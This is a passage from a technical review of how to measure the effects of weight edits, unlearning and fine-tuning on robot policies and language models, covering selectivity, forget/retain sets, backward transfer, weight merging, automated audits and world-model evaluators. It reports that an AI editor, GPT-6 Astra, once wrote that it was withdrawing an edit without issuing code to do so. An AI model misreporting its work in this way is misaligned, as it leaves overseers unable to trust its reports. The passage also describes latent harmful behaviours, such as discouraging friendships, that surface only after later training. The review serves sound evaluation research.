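Astra chose u to be at right angles to the average internal vectors of 24 plain instructions and 32 rewordings. Even so, in the 420 held-out trials with plain instructions, where the gate should have stayed shut, the edit fixed 14 trials and broke 12. Some of those changes may be noise, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the gate could leak because protecting an average does not protect every instruction, and because the edit overwrote existing parts of the network that plain instructions may use.

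### Edit size and selectivity

Making a smaller change to the weights does not make an edit more selective. Abbas and Seraj's ungated head edit was the smallest change to the head's weight matrix that would produce the desired corrections, yet it closed the gripper too early in nearly every trial. In the two-component example, the more selective edit is the larger change, because its gated detector is about three times as long as the ungated one.

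The size of an edit depends on whether one counts the numbers needed to store it or the weights it changes. The smaller version of the vision-language model edit takes 5.3 million numbers to store, or 0.16% of the policy's parameter count, but applying it changes 248 million weights, or 7.4%. Abbas and Seraj did not run this version on other tasks, so there is no evidence that it is more selective than the full version.

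Studies outside robotics also found that changing fewer parameters or layers does not always make an edit more selective. *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026) compared ways of removing an unwanted response from a network. An edit to 142 parameters left 6% of the response, and an edit to 10,122 left 5%. Edits made by a language model disturbed the rest of the network least, although they changed about 10,000 parameters and another method changed only 1,533. In *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026), a method that edited several layers of a language model sometimes had better specificity than one that edited a single layer.

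The total magnitude of the change is a better warning sign than the number of weights. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies that link very large updates to overfitting and even to the collapse of a model. The action-expert edit fits that pattern. But magnitude doesn't measure selectivity either, since the random control for the cube-and-banana repair had the same magnitude as the repair and no detectable effect.

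### Blind editors and declined edits

Abbas and Seraj ran seven Claude Opus editors in isolation, each with one failing task and no access to the researchers' own findings. Each could test at most two edits in practice, then had to submit one of them or the unedited policy. Three submitted edits and four submitted the unedited policy. Only the cube-and-banana edit, the gated one described above, produced a significant gain on held-out starts, from 11 to 27 of 64.

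That editor had replayed 16 early releases with the instruction "Put the cube in the bowl", and the robot kept hold of the cube every time. It reached the same diagnosis as the researchers without seeing theirs, which makes the diagnosis more credible. Another editor failed when it tried to correct where the robot puts a cube relative to a bowl by shifting the internal vector for "left" towards "front". The shift corrected the movement by about a third, but it also made the gripper open when it should have closed.

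One success in seven is too little evidence to estimate how often such editing works. Each kind of failure had only one task and one editor, so a different task or a second attempt might have gone differently. Four editors also stopped after a single candidate because they had to wait 25 to 30 minutes for each simulation. The study provides little evidence about selectivity, because the final test scored each submission only on the task it was meant to repair.

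Zhang and colleagues ran 16 editing sessions with GPT-6 Astra. In three sessions it edited the word table, and it kept all three edits, which worked. In the other 13, it declined to submit an edit 12 times and kept one edit, which raised successes only from 336 to 341 of 700 (p = 0.54).

An edit that doesn't help can still do harm, so it is useful that Astra can decline to submit one. But its 12 refusals do not show that it can tell good edits from bad ones, since an editor that always refused would have declined all 13. Zhang and colleagues tested five of the declined edits on held-out trials, and two produced gains with p below 0.05. The sessions were also not all independent, since three started from an earlier session's notes and edit.

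Declining an edit also does not guarantee that the original weights are back in place. In one session, Astra wrote code to remove 308 altered blocks of weights, but the software never ran it. In another, it wrote that it was withdrawing the edit but issued no code to do so. After such a session, an engineer should compare the policy's weight files with the originals before using the policy.

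## Measuring what unlearning and fine-tuning remove

Unlearning is harder to check than a repair because a robot can stop doing something while its policy keeps most of what it needs to start again. After fine-tuning, a policy may also keep most of an old skill that it seems to have lost.

### Forget, retain and boundary sets

Someone who wants to remove a behaviour sorts the recorded demonstrations into sets. The forget set contains examples of the unwanted behaviour, so it serves as the target set. The retain set contains examples of what the policy should keep doing. The boundary set contains the retained examples that most resemble those in the forget set.

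A tester can compare the edited policy with the unedited one on the retain and boundary sets. On the forget set, that comparison shows only that something changed. Unlearning researchers therefore prefer to compare the edited policy with a new one trained in the same way on everything except the forget set. The new policy shows what the robot would do if it had never seen the removed examples.

The two references can differ. A demonstration that ends with a toppled cup may still teach a useful way of grasping it, so a policy retrained without that demonstration may also grasp the cup differently. The grasp should stay as it was if the owner only wants the toppling to stop, but it should also match the retrained policy's if the person who recorded the demonstration has withdrawn consent.

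### VLA-Forget

*VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) builds an unlearning method around these three sets and applies it to OpenVLA and to π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens. The method freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices called LoRA adapters. Training makes the recorded actions in the forget set less likely and keeps the policy's outputs on the retain set close to the original ones. It also limits changes to the policy's internal representation of images from the retain and boundary sets.

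They took their data from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot recordings, and from PushT, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a goal. They evaluated each edit with six metrics:

| Metric | What it measures | Better |
|---|---|---|
| FC | Action loss on the forget set | Higher |
| RC | A score based on action loss on the retain set | Higher |
| FAD | Fall in action accuracy on the forget set | Higher |
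| RAD | Fall in action accuracy on the retain set | Lower |
| TSR | Success rate in rollouts | Higher |
| SVR | Share of rollouts with an unsafe or forbidden action | Lower |

They compared VLA-Forget with four older methods. SSD weakens the weights that matter most to the forget set, and SalUn updates only the weights it ranks as most important. Gradient ascent simply trains the policy to do worse on the forget set, and NPO is a gentler alternative based on preferences. These are the results for OpenVLA on Open X-Embodiment:

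| Method | FC | RC | FAD | RAD | TSR | SVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78 | 83 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 68% | 17% |
| SalUn | 89 | 88 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 71% | 12% |
| Gradient ascent | 93 | 60 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 40% | 5% |
| NPO | 90 | 88 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 74% | 8% |
| VLA-Forget | 93 | 91 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 78% | 5% |

VLA-Forget offers the best compromise of the five, but the results include neither the unedited policy nor a retrained one, so we can't tell whether 78% success is a loss. RAD does compare the edited policy with the original. After the edit, accuracy on behaviour the policy was supposed to keep was 21 percentage points lower. Even with the gentlest learning rate that Ranjan and Polyzou tried, it fell by 18 points. They report no separate score for the boundary set, where damage is most likely.

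The violation rate is also easy to misread. Gradient ascent matched VLA-Forget's 5%, but its policy succeeded only 40% of the time, and a robot that does little will seldom do anything forbidden. When Ranjan and Polyzou compressed the weights to four bits each, violations rose from 5% to 16% after gradient ascent and from 5% to 8% after VLA-Forget. Some of the forbidden behaviour had probably survived the edit, at least with gradient ascent.

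### Why a higher action loss is weak evidence

The action loss for a recorded action is −log p, where p is the probability that the policy assigns to it. Suppose unlearning lowers p from 0.9 to 0.4, but the action remains the most likely one. The loss rises from 0.11 to 0.92, yet a robot that always takes the most likely action still takes this one.

Accuracy would reveal that problem, but it has a similar weakness. OpenVLA divides each dimension of movement into bins and outputs one bin as a token. If an edit shifts every choice to the neighbouring bin, accuracy falls to zero while the arm follows nearly the same path. The loss also rises when an edit damages the policy in general.

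*Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this gap between loss and behaviour. In simulated PushT, gradient ascent raised the loss on the removed demonstrations by 40% to 78%, but the success rate rose by only 1.6 points, which is within chance variation.

### Comparing an edit with retraining

Li and colleagues also ran the most informative test of unlearning on a physical robot. They recorded 130 demonstrations of an arm moving a cup, 30 of which taught it to release the cup in the wrong place and knock things over. They trained policies on all 130, tried to remove the effect of those 30, and compared the resulting policies with ones retrained on the other 100.

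They tested three edits. "Redirect" trained the policy towards actions from good demonstrations at the moments where the bad ones went wrong. Gradient ascent raised the loss on the 30 bad demonstrations. The control was plain fine-tuning on the 100 good demonstrations. They applied each edit to ACT, a policy trained from scratch, and to π0.5 with a LoRA adapter. For π0.5, retraining meant fitting a new adapter to the same base model.

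| Policy | ACT, successes in 20 | π0.5, successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the 30 | 20 | 19 |
| Redirect | 18 | 17 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 9 | 18 |
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 8 |
| Unedited | 5 | 2 |

People scored the videos without knowing which policy they were watching. In 17 of its 18 failures, the unedited π0.5 swayed and knocked something over. After redirect, the policy failed three times, each time by dropping the cup short of its target. The edit had apparently stopped the unwanted behaviour, although 20 trials can't rule out that it still happens occasionally. Li and colleagues also tested the policies one after another, so changes in the robot or the room could have affected the comparison.

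The results were less favourable when measured by the policies' actions. Li and colleagues replayed recorded inputs from the moments where the bad demonstrations diverged from the good ones, and measured how far each ACT policy's actions were from a retrained policy's. Independently retrained policies differed from one another by 1.81 units on average, which is the floor for this comparison. The unedited policy was 3.99 units away and redirect was 3.45, so redirect closed only a quarter of the gap to that floor. It closed 75% when all 50 planned actions were counted instead of the 25 the robot executes. For π0.5, plain fine-tuning closed less than 5% of the gap, yet the robot succeeded 18 times.

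A membership attack tests whether an outsider could tell that a policy had trained on the removed demonstrations. It compares the policy's loss on those 30 demonstrations with its loss on 10 similar ones it has never seen. The result is an AUC, the probability that a removed demonstration has a lower loss than an unseen one. The retrained ACT policies averaged 0.639, while the unedited policy and redirect both scored 1.000.

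Redirect changed the policy only where it needed to. The bad demonstrations went wrong in 8.6% of their frames, and on those frames the edited policy's loss was close to a retrained policy's. The edited policy retained the rest of each demonstration, and the attack averages over the whole demonstration.

Gradient ascent had the opposite result on the same ACT policy, lowering the AUC to 0.533 but doubling the distance between its actions and those of the retrained policy. Its loss on the removed demonstrations was 83% higher than a retrained policy's, which would itself suggest to an outsider that someone had edited the policy. The AUC does not reflect this because it depends only on the order of the losses. The outcome also varied between training runs. The same number of ascent steps left the AUC at 0.86 and 0.91 for two other policies trained by the same recipe.

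To combine the measures, Li and colleagues trained 19 policies without the bad demonstrations and tested whether each edited ACT policy could be distinguished from them. Every edited policy was further from the retrained group than any of the group's own members. This gives p = 1/20, the lowest value possible with 19 retrained policies, but the gap was large, with edited policies scoring at least 16 on a scale of unusualness and no retrained policy scoring above 3.4.

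The grasp shows why the choice of reference matters. The standard deviation of the arm's angle when it grasped the cup was 0.8° with the retrained π0.5, 5.9° with the unedited policy and 5.8° to 8.8° after the edits. Redirect left it at 5.8°, which should please an owner who wanted only to stop the toppling, but someone who had asked for their data to be deleted could object that the data still influenced the policy.

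### Unlearning state hallucination

Sometimes the unwanted behaviour is a recurring mistake rather than something learned from a few demonstrations. A robot may close its gripper without grasping anything, move the empty gripper across the table and open it over the plate. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls this state hallucination, because the policy acts as if it had reached a state it hasn't reached.

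They split the policy's internal vectors into sparse features, as Jin and colleagues did, and looked for those more active in failures with hallucination than in other failures or in successes. Each feature was tied to a region of the image, such as the gripper. They trained LoRA adapters to suppress the five features most associated with hallucination and strengthen five associated with success.

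| Policy and benchmark | Edit | Rollouts with hallucination | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Plus | None | 70.0% | 26.0% |
| | Gradient ascent | 84.0% | 0.0% |
| | Sparse features | 44.0% | 58.0% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | None | 40.0% | 41.9% |
| | Gradient ascent | 60.0% | 4.8% |
| | Sparse features | 22.9% | 54.3% |

Most of this gain came from suppressing the unwanted features. Training without strengthening the success features lowered average success only from 56.2% to 55.2%. On a real Franka arm, the full edit raised the rate of successes without hallucination by an average of 20 points across the two policies.

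Hallucination counts for individual stages can be misleading. With π0.5, gradient ascent eliminated hallucinations during the carrying and placing stages, but only because the robot almost never got that far. It closed its gripper on nothing in 60% of rollouts, up from 39% before the edit.

Lee and colleagues report that the sparse-feature edit preserved 89% of earlier good behaviour. This average mixes whole tasks that had succeeded with single stages that had been free of hallucination, so it doesn't give the number of tasks the edit broke. They also measured it on the pick-and-place tasks that the edit was meant to improve. It is useful evidence about damage within those tasks, but it doesn't show whether the robot can still open a drawer or press a button as well as before.

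### Backward transfer

Fine-tuning for a new task can remove behaviour that nobody wanted to lose. Researchers who train one policy on a series of tasks measure this with backward transfer:

backward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) Σ (R_T,i − R_i,i), summing i from 1 to T − 1

T is the number of tasks, and R_j,i is the success rate on task i after training on task j. The formula compares the success rate on each earlier task at the end with the rate just after the policy learned it. For example:

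| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90% | | |
| After training on task 2 | 70% | 80% | |
| After training on task 3 | 60% | 85% | 85% |

Backward transfer is ½[(60 − 90) + (85 − 80)] = −12.5 points. A negative value means forgetting. Task 1 lost 30 points and task 2 gained 5, but the average does not show these changes separately.

Some studies report negative backward transfer, which averages the performance loss on each task over every later stage instead of using only the last one. A positive value means forgetting. In the example, task 1 lost 20 points and then 30, an average of 25. Task 2 gained 5 points, which counts as a loss of −5, so the average over the two tasks is 10 points.

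A policy that never learned a task can score well on either measure, because it has nothing to forget. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), for example, a version of π0 trained from scratch forgot as little as the pretrained version, but its average success rate was 66% instead of 86%. Reports of backward transfer should therefore always include the success rates.

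### Forgetting tasks and forgetting answers

That study trained π0 and GR00T N1.5 on LIBERO tasks one after another, mixing stored samples from earlier tasks into the training for each new one (experience replay). With about 20% of the old data, π0 lost nothing on average and GR00T lost 3 points, while three smaller policies trained from scratch lost 13 to 25 points. With only 2%, the two VLA policies lost 10 to 20 points and the smaller ones lost 40 to 50.

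This resistance to forgetting depended on replay. Without any old data, π0 lost 70 points on one group of LIBERO tasks and GR00T lost 75. Fine-tuning a VLA policy on new demonstrations alone is therefore likely to cause severe forgetting.

Even then, much of the lost skill seems recoverable. When the researchers trained π0 again on a task it had apparently forgotten, it regained its best success rate in 6% to 11% of the steps it had first needed. A small policy needed 33% to 187%. The same test would be useful after unlearning. If a few training steps bring back the removed behaviour, the edit probably suppressed it without erasing it. A tester would have to compare this relearning speed with that of a policy retrained without the forget set, since that policy might also learn the behaviour quickly from related skills.

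Other studies report severe forgetting of a different ability, answering questions about images. *TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning the vision-language model Qwen3-VL on robot data lowered its score on POPE, a yes-or-no test about which objects are in a picture, from 88.87% to 0.04%. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) compares π0.5 with PaliGemma, the model it was built on. On VQAv2, a standard set of image questions, PaliGemma answered 53.8% correctly and π0.5 answered 8.2%. The same π0.5 succeeded in 88% to 96% of trials in three groups of LIBERO tasks.

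These findings are compatible, because a policy can act well while being almost unable to answer in words. But the type of test explains only part of the difference, because the training data also differed. The encouraging results come from training that included old data, while Qwen3-VL's collapse followed training on robot data alone. When Yu and colleagues mixed in one ordinary image question for each robot example, performance still declined steeply. Replaying old data may therefore protect motor skills better than question answering. Testing this would require measuring both abilities before and after the same fine-tuning.

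Losing the ability to answer questions may matter even for a robot that never has to speak. Yu and colleagues added a second, frozen copy of the original vision-language model to their policy. The policy succeeded in 64.5% of trials on a simulated benchmark, compared with 58.8% when training could also change the second copy. Both versions were the same size, so the preserved representations probably helped the robot choose its actions.

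### The fall to 0.04%

Guessing on a yes-or-no test scores about 50%. A model that still answered "yes" or "no" could score 0.04% only by recognising the objects in the pictures and then giving the wrong answer almost every time. More likely, the model no longer produced a recognisable answer. Training on robot data does nothing to keep a model writing words, and a scoring program may mark anything other than "yes" or "no" as wrong.

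Yu and colleagues do not state how they scored the answers, and the scoring method could also explain the result. Researchers often report POPE results as an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of the objects present that it finds. A model that always answered "no" would have an F1 score of zero, even though about half of its answers would be right.

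Either way, the figure does not measure how much knowledge the model lost. A tester could learn more by reading some of the outputs, reporting the share of valid answers, and checking whether the model gives "yes" or "no" the higher probability as its next word. The tester could also train the model for a few steps on the answer format, using questions unrelated to the test. If the score then jumped back, most of the knowledge must have survived.

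Aissi and colleagues' examples suggest that the answer is somewhere in between. When asked to describe a kitchen scene, π0.5 produced relevant fragments such as "Kitchen pan" and "Robot" but no proper description, so it evidently still recognised some of the scene.

### Answering by placing a cube

Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, get round the format problem in another way, by having the robot answer with its arm. In their test, Act2Answer, a simulated robot has a cube and two pictures in front of it and is told to put the cube on the picture that answers a question. They adapted the 1,720 questions from existing tests for vision-language models. The questions cover 12 categories, including colour, counting, emotions, traffic and celebrities.

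Each question appears twice, with the pictures swapped, so a policy that always chooses the left picture scores exactly 50%. An answer counts as correct if the cube ends up within a set distance of the correct picture.

Kachaev and colleagues interpret a score near 50% as a lack of usable knowledge. They attribute a score well below 50% to a failure of language understanding or vision, which may lead the policy to place cubes on neither picture or consistently on the wrong one. But inaccurate placement can also lower the score. If a policy puts the cube on the right picture in 40% of trials, on the wrong one in 20% and somewhere else in the rest, it scores 40%, even though the cube is on the right picture in two thirds of the trials where it lands on either picture. Reporting all three percentages would distinguish inaccurate placement from a lack of knowledge.

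Kachaev and colleagues compared seven VLA policies with the vision-language models they came from. The policies performed well on simple concepts but showed larger gaps on richer ones. Policies whose training had included image questions tended to retain more. Some of each gap may reflect motor errors, because the original models answer in text while the policies have to move a cube. The simple questions help check for this, since a policy that places the cube correctly for colours but not for emotions can carry out the movement.

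They also trained simple classifiers to predict the right answer from the policy's internal vectors. The classifiers were most accurate on the middle layers and less accurate on the upper ones. They sometimes predicted the right answer even when the robot chose the wrong picture, which means that in those cases the vectors contained the information but the policy did not act on it.

A tester could measure an edit's effect by asking the policy the same questions before and after the edit, then counting the answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Both versions would answer with the same kind of movement, so this comparison is fairer than one between a policy and a text model. An edit that affects how the robot grasps could still change the scores without affecting its knowledge.

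### Merging old and new weights

Some researchers try to restore lost abilities by mixing the original weights back in. The simplest merge is

θ_merged = θ_old + α(θ_new − θ_old)

where α = 0 gives the original model and α = 1 the fine-tuned one. Evaluating a merge means testing the old abilities and the new ones together, since either alone is easy to preserve by choosing α = 0 or 1.

Aissi and colleagues merged PaliGemma with π0-FAST and with π0.5. Their method splits the weight difference in each layer into components and learns a separate α for each of the roughly 380,000 components. They measured performance on image captioning, VQAv2, questions about robot scenes, and LIBERO tasks. The table gives two of these measures, with LIBERO success averaged over three groups of tasks.

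| Model | VQAv2 | LIBERO success |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 9.9% | 80% |
| π0-FAST, single α of 0.3 | 32.4% | 0% |
| π0-FAST, single α of 0.9 | 9.0% | 12% |
| π0-FAST, one α per component | 28.9% | 71% |
| π0.5 | 8.2% | 91% |
| π0.5, one α per layer | 38.2% | 4% |
| π0.5, one α per component | 48.7% | 90% |

Using a single α for all components works badly. Moving π0-FAST's weights just a tenth of the way back towards PaliGemma cut its success from 80% to 12% without improving its answers. With one α per component, the merged π0.5 regained about 89% of the lost accuracy on VQAv2 with almost no drop in average success. The merged π0-FAST regained less and lost 9 points of success. On the questions about robot scenes, the merged π0.5 recovered 60% to 80% of what π0.5 had lost, depending on the type of question.

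Aissi and colleagues learned the values of α from LIBERO recordings, using π0.5's or π0-FAST's own actions as the targets to imitate. Success on LIBERO therefore tests the merge on familiar tasks, and the merge could have harmed the original policy's other skills more.

A merge takes the knowledge from the stored original, so its success does not prove that the fine-tuned policy still had that knowledge. That has to be tested on the fine-tuned policy alone, for example by checking whether it relearns the knowledge quickly, whether classifiers can detect the knowledge in its internal vectors, or whether it can answer questions by moving a cube.

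## Searching for side effects that nobody predicted

Abbas and Seraj discovered that the cube-and-banana repair also helps the robot pick up eyeglasses because they happened to include that task among the 15 they tried. RoboLab has more than 100 other tasks, each with many possible wordings and layouts, so the repair may have caused equally large changes that nobody has seen. Even a carefully planned test suite covers only the changes people imagined and a few they find by luck.

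A search uses a procedure to decide where to look. Most of the evidence that searching works comes from language models, because they are much cheaper to run than robots.

### Cross-effect matrices

One way to find links between behaviours is to change each behaviour in turn and measure all the others. The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each behaviour changed and a column for each behaviour measured. Abbas and Seraj's trial on 15 other tasks is in effect one row of such a matrix.

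Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, built matrices for three small language models and 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, empathy and showing initiative. For each behaviour i, they found a direction vᵢ by comparing the model's internal vectors on prompts that express the behaviour with those on prompts that suppress it. They then added a multiple of vᵢ to the internal vectors at one layer while the model answered 96 prompts, four times at each of five strengths. A separate language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The entry Mᵢⱼ is the average rate at which the score for behaviour j changes as the steering towards i gets stronger. Each matrix required about 128,000 answers.

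Side effects were common. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours showed a significant effect, and the median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering worked reliably for 47 to 52 of the behaviours, depending on the model. On the smallest model, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed only nine. In a small check, random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects do not come from disturbing the model in general.

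Steering one behaviour often affects a second differently from how steering the second affects the first. Making the smallest model more thorough also made it disclose its uncertainty more, but making it disclose its uncertainty more made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Similarity between two steering directions can't predict these opposite effects, because it is the same whichever direction comes first, yet it is commonly used to predict side effects. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation.

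Ong and colleagues instead forecast each effect as

M̂ᵢⱼ = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

Here rⱼ is a probe, a direction that predicts the score for behaviour j from the model's internal vectors. The matrix W predicts how a change at the steered layer will look a few layers later, where the probes apply. Both come from unsteered answers, at most about 2,000 per model.

The forecast can predict opposite effects because the direction that produces a behaviour (v) can differ from the direction that reveals it (r). Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, behaviour A has v = (1, 0) and r = (1, −1), and behaviour B has v = (0, 1) and r = (1, 1). Steering towards A raises B by (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1, but steering towards B lowers A by 1, since (0, 1) · (1, −1) = −1. The similarity shortcut would predict no effect either way because the two steering directions are at right angles.

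For behaviours left out of the fitting, the forecast got the sign right for 68% to 78% of the pairs with the largest predicted effects, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The forecast was less good at ranking effects by size. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, while measurement noise would have allowed about 0.8 to 0.9. A simple list of the behaviours that tend to change regardless of what is steered was better at identifying the largest effects, but making it requires a measured matrix.

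These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. They also depend on the scoring model, whose rankings agreed well with a human rater's on only four of the 15 behaviours checked. Such a forecast could help a tester decide what to measure first, but it can't replace the measurement, because a quarter to a third of even the strongest predictions were in the wrong direction.

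All of this evidence comes from language models, but steering also works on robots. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) steered policies that follow written directions through buildings, and used steering to help a real robot recover in unfamiliar surroundings. A matrix for a robot arm could cover behaviours such as moving left, closing the gripper early and holding on to objects, with event logs replacing the scoring model.

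Steering 20 behaviours at five strengths, from 32 starts on each of 15 tasks, would take 48,000 rollouts. Replaying recorded inputs through the steered policy would be a much quicker first pass. The effects of a weight edit are harder to forecast, because the edit adds a different vector for each input. A tester could record the vectors it adds on each task and use their average in place of vᵢ, but no one has yet shown that this would predict a robot's behaviour.

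Ong and colleagues found that about 64% of the variation in each matrix followed a single pattern, in which the model became either more elaborate or more terse. If robot policies have a similar pattern, such as a general tendency to hold on or let go, a few well-chosen measurements could reveal many side effects.

### Automated audits

A cross-effect matrix can only show changes in behaviours that were listed in advance. An automated audit makes its list after the edit, by having a language model compare the outputs of the edited and unedited versions and describe how they differ.

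In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) sort a large collection of prompts by topic and collect answers from the edited and unedited versions of a model. For each topic, GPT-5 reads about 20 answers from each version and writes a hypothesis about how they differ. A second language model then reads the hypothesis and a new answer, without being told which version produced the answer, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the hypothesis's description of the unedited version.

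If the hypothesis is useful, a randomly chosen answer from the unedited version should usually get a higher rating than one from the edited version. The AUC is the probability that it does, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Pope and colleagues test whether each AUC is above 0.5 and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The correction sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 · i/m, where i is its place in the order. It accepts every hypothesis up to that point. On average, at most about 5% of the accepted hypotheses should be false.

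They applied the audit to three altered models. The first was Llama 3.1, broadly changed by training on another model's written reasoning. The second was Llama 3, into which they had inserted ten facts using ROME. The third was Llama 2, which other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of accepted hypotheses over three runs.

| Change to the model | Statements about personality and values (135 topics) | Unfinished sentences from Wikipedia (50 topics) | Questions that invite common misconceptions (15 topics) |
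|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten inserted facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The inserted facts had side effects that nobody would have thought to test for. One fact placed a man's death in Tirana, the capital of Albania, and another placed a death in Tajikistan. Afterwards, the model repeatedly brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. When asked to complete sentences about entertainers, it often described them as exiles or political prisoners. It also turned open questions into questionnaires and justified deception more often.

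A standard test had missed almost all of this. The test uses yes-or-no questions about whether the model agrees with statements about personality and values. The probability of agreement had changed by only about 1.5 percentage points on average, even though the model wrote very different things when it could answer freely.

Pope and colleagues guard against false positives by testing every hypothesis on prompts that GPT-5 did not see, hiding which version wrote each answer, and correcting for the number of tests. They also cite the 0 out of 135 in the table as evidence that the method does not invent differences. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the two versions did differ and nobody knows in how many ways. Comparing a model with itself would be a stricter check, since every accepted hypothesis would then be a false positive.

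To test whether the audit misses differences, they gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction to answer like a certain kind of person, such as someone interested in music. They tried 36 such instructions four times each, and the audit identified the hidden trait every time, using only prompts on other topics. These are large changes, though, and the audit could easily miss a small one. With 200 ratings per hypothesis, the AUC may have to reach about 0.64 to pass the strictest threshold.

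The number of accepted hypotheses also depends on the rating model. For the inserted facts, it averaged 29 per set of prompts with one rating model and 14 with another. An accepted hypothesis may contain wrong details, because it only has to help tell the two versions apart.

Even a thorough audit can miss a side effect that has not appeared yet. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), Hahm, Jin and colleagues trained language models on documents about invented characters. One of them, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. After this training, the models did neither. But when the researchers then trained them only to explain science in Ducky's style, the models also began urging users to let their friendships go.

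Across three characters and two models, the second behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, and in none from models not trained on the documents. In one of the models, training on similar but unrelated behaviours produced it in at most 10% of answers. Even a tester who asked exactly the right questions after the first round of training would have found nothing. If robot policies can acquire such hidden links, testers would need to repeat the tests after every later edit.

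These audits have been shown to work only on text. On a robot, the language model would compare event logs or videos of rollouts instead of written answers, and a second model would rate new rollouts without labels showing which policy produced them. With 400 ratings for each of 15 tasks, the audit would need 6,000 new rollouts, half from each policy. The method seems well suited to differences such as "the edited policy holds objects for longer", which are easy to notice in a log but do not appear in a success count.

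### Searching for states where two policies disagree

Audits compare typical behaviour, so they can miss a rare failure. Search-based testing looks for rare failures by steering a simulation towards situations where the policy is likely to go wrong.

In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) did this for policies that play Super Mario Bros. or cross a grid of obstacles. Their program first looks for any way to finish the level. Whenever a move kills Mario, it backs up and tries another. The places where it had to back up are dangerous, because one action there leads to death and another does not. Tappler and colleagues start the trained policy at these places and check whether it survives.

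They also use a genetic algorithm to produce varied successful runs. It inserts, removes and replaces actions, joins the start of one run to the end of another, and favours runs that earn a high reward or reach new states. If the policy fails a test, they train it further on safe runs that pass near the point of failure, then test it again. This repaired most of the failures they had found, but just training for longer did not make the policies safer.

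A search for side effects instead of failures would have to favour states where the edited and unedited policies behave differently. Dangerous states would still be a good starting point, since a small change in the action there can change the outcome.

A search for the largest disagreement between the two policies also tends to pick out differences that arose by chance. Suppose a tester runs each policy five times from each of 1,000 starts, and both policies have a 50% chance of success from every start. For each start, the chance that the unedited policy succeeds all five times and the edited one fails all five times is 1 in 1,024. On average, about one start will therefore make the edit look very harmful even though it had no effect. As with the worst task in a suite, the tester has to repeat the most suspicious starts.

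Such a search also can't measure how often a side effect occurs, because it deliberately picks unusual states. Estimating the average side effect still requires a random sample. The tester should limit the search to scenes the robot could plausibly encounter, because otherwise it may concentrate on implausible ones, such as bowls balanced on the edge of the table.

Tappler and colleagues tested their method on a game and grid worlds, not on robots. The method must return to an earlier state thousands of times, which is possible with a robot arm in a simulator but not in a real kitchen.

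### World models as evaluators

A world model is a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will see after a given action. Starting from one photograph of a real kitchen, a tester could in principle simulate thousands of rollouts without running a physical robot. Of the methods described here, this one has the most evidence from robots, but that evidence is about comparing whole policies.

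In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their world model on six policies from RoboArena, a public ranking based on trials with real robots, using 90 matched sessions for each policy. The model received the first image of each session and the policy's sequence of actions, then generated a video of what would happen. GPT-5 judged from the videos whether the robot had succeeded. The predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.983, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points.

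Such a high correlation is possible because the policies are so different. Suppose the predicted rate equals the real rate plus an unrelated error, and that the real rates have standard deviation σ and the errors have standard deviation e. The correlation is then

r = σ / √(σ² + e²)

If σ is 20 percentage points, a correlation of 0.983 corresponds to an error of about 3.7 points. If the same world model, with the same error, compared versions of one policy whose real success rates had a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation would fall to about 0.26, and the predicted order would often be wrong. The errors may partly cancel when two versions behave alike, but a test on six different policies can't show whether they do. Two of the policies in Tu and colleagues' test differed by a single real success, and the world model predicted a tie.

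The number of sessions also limits which changes can be detected. Even with a perfect world model, 90 pairs are only enough to reliably detect a change of about 16 percentage points or more if 30% of pairs differ. Generating more rollouts would make smaller changes detectable, but it would not correct any systematic errors in the world model.

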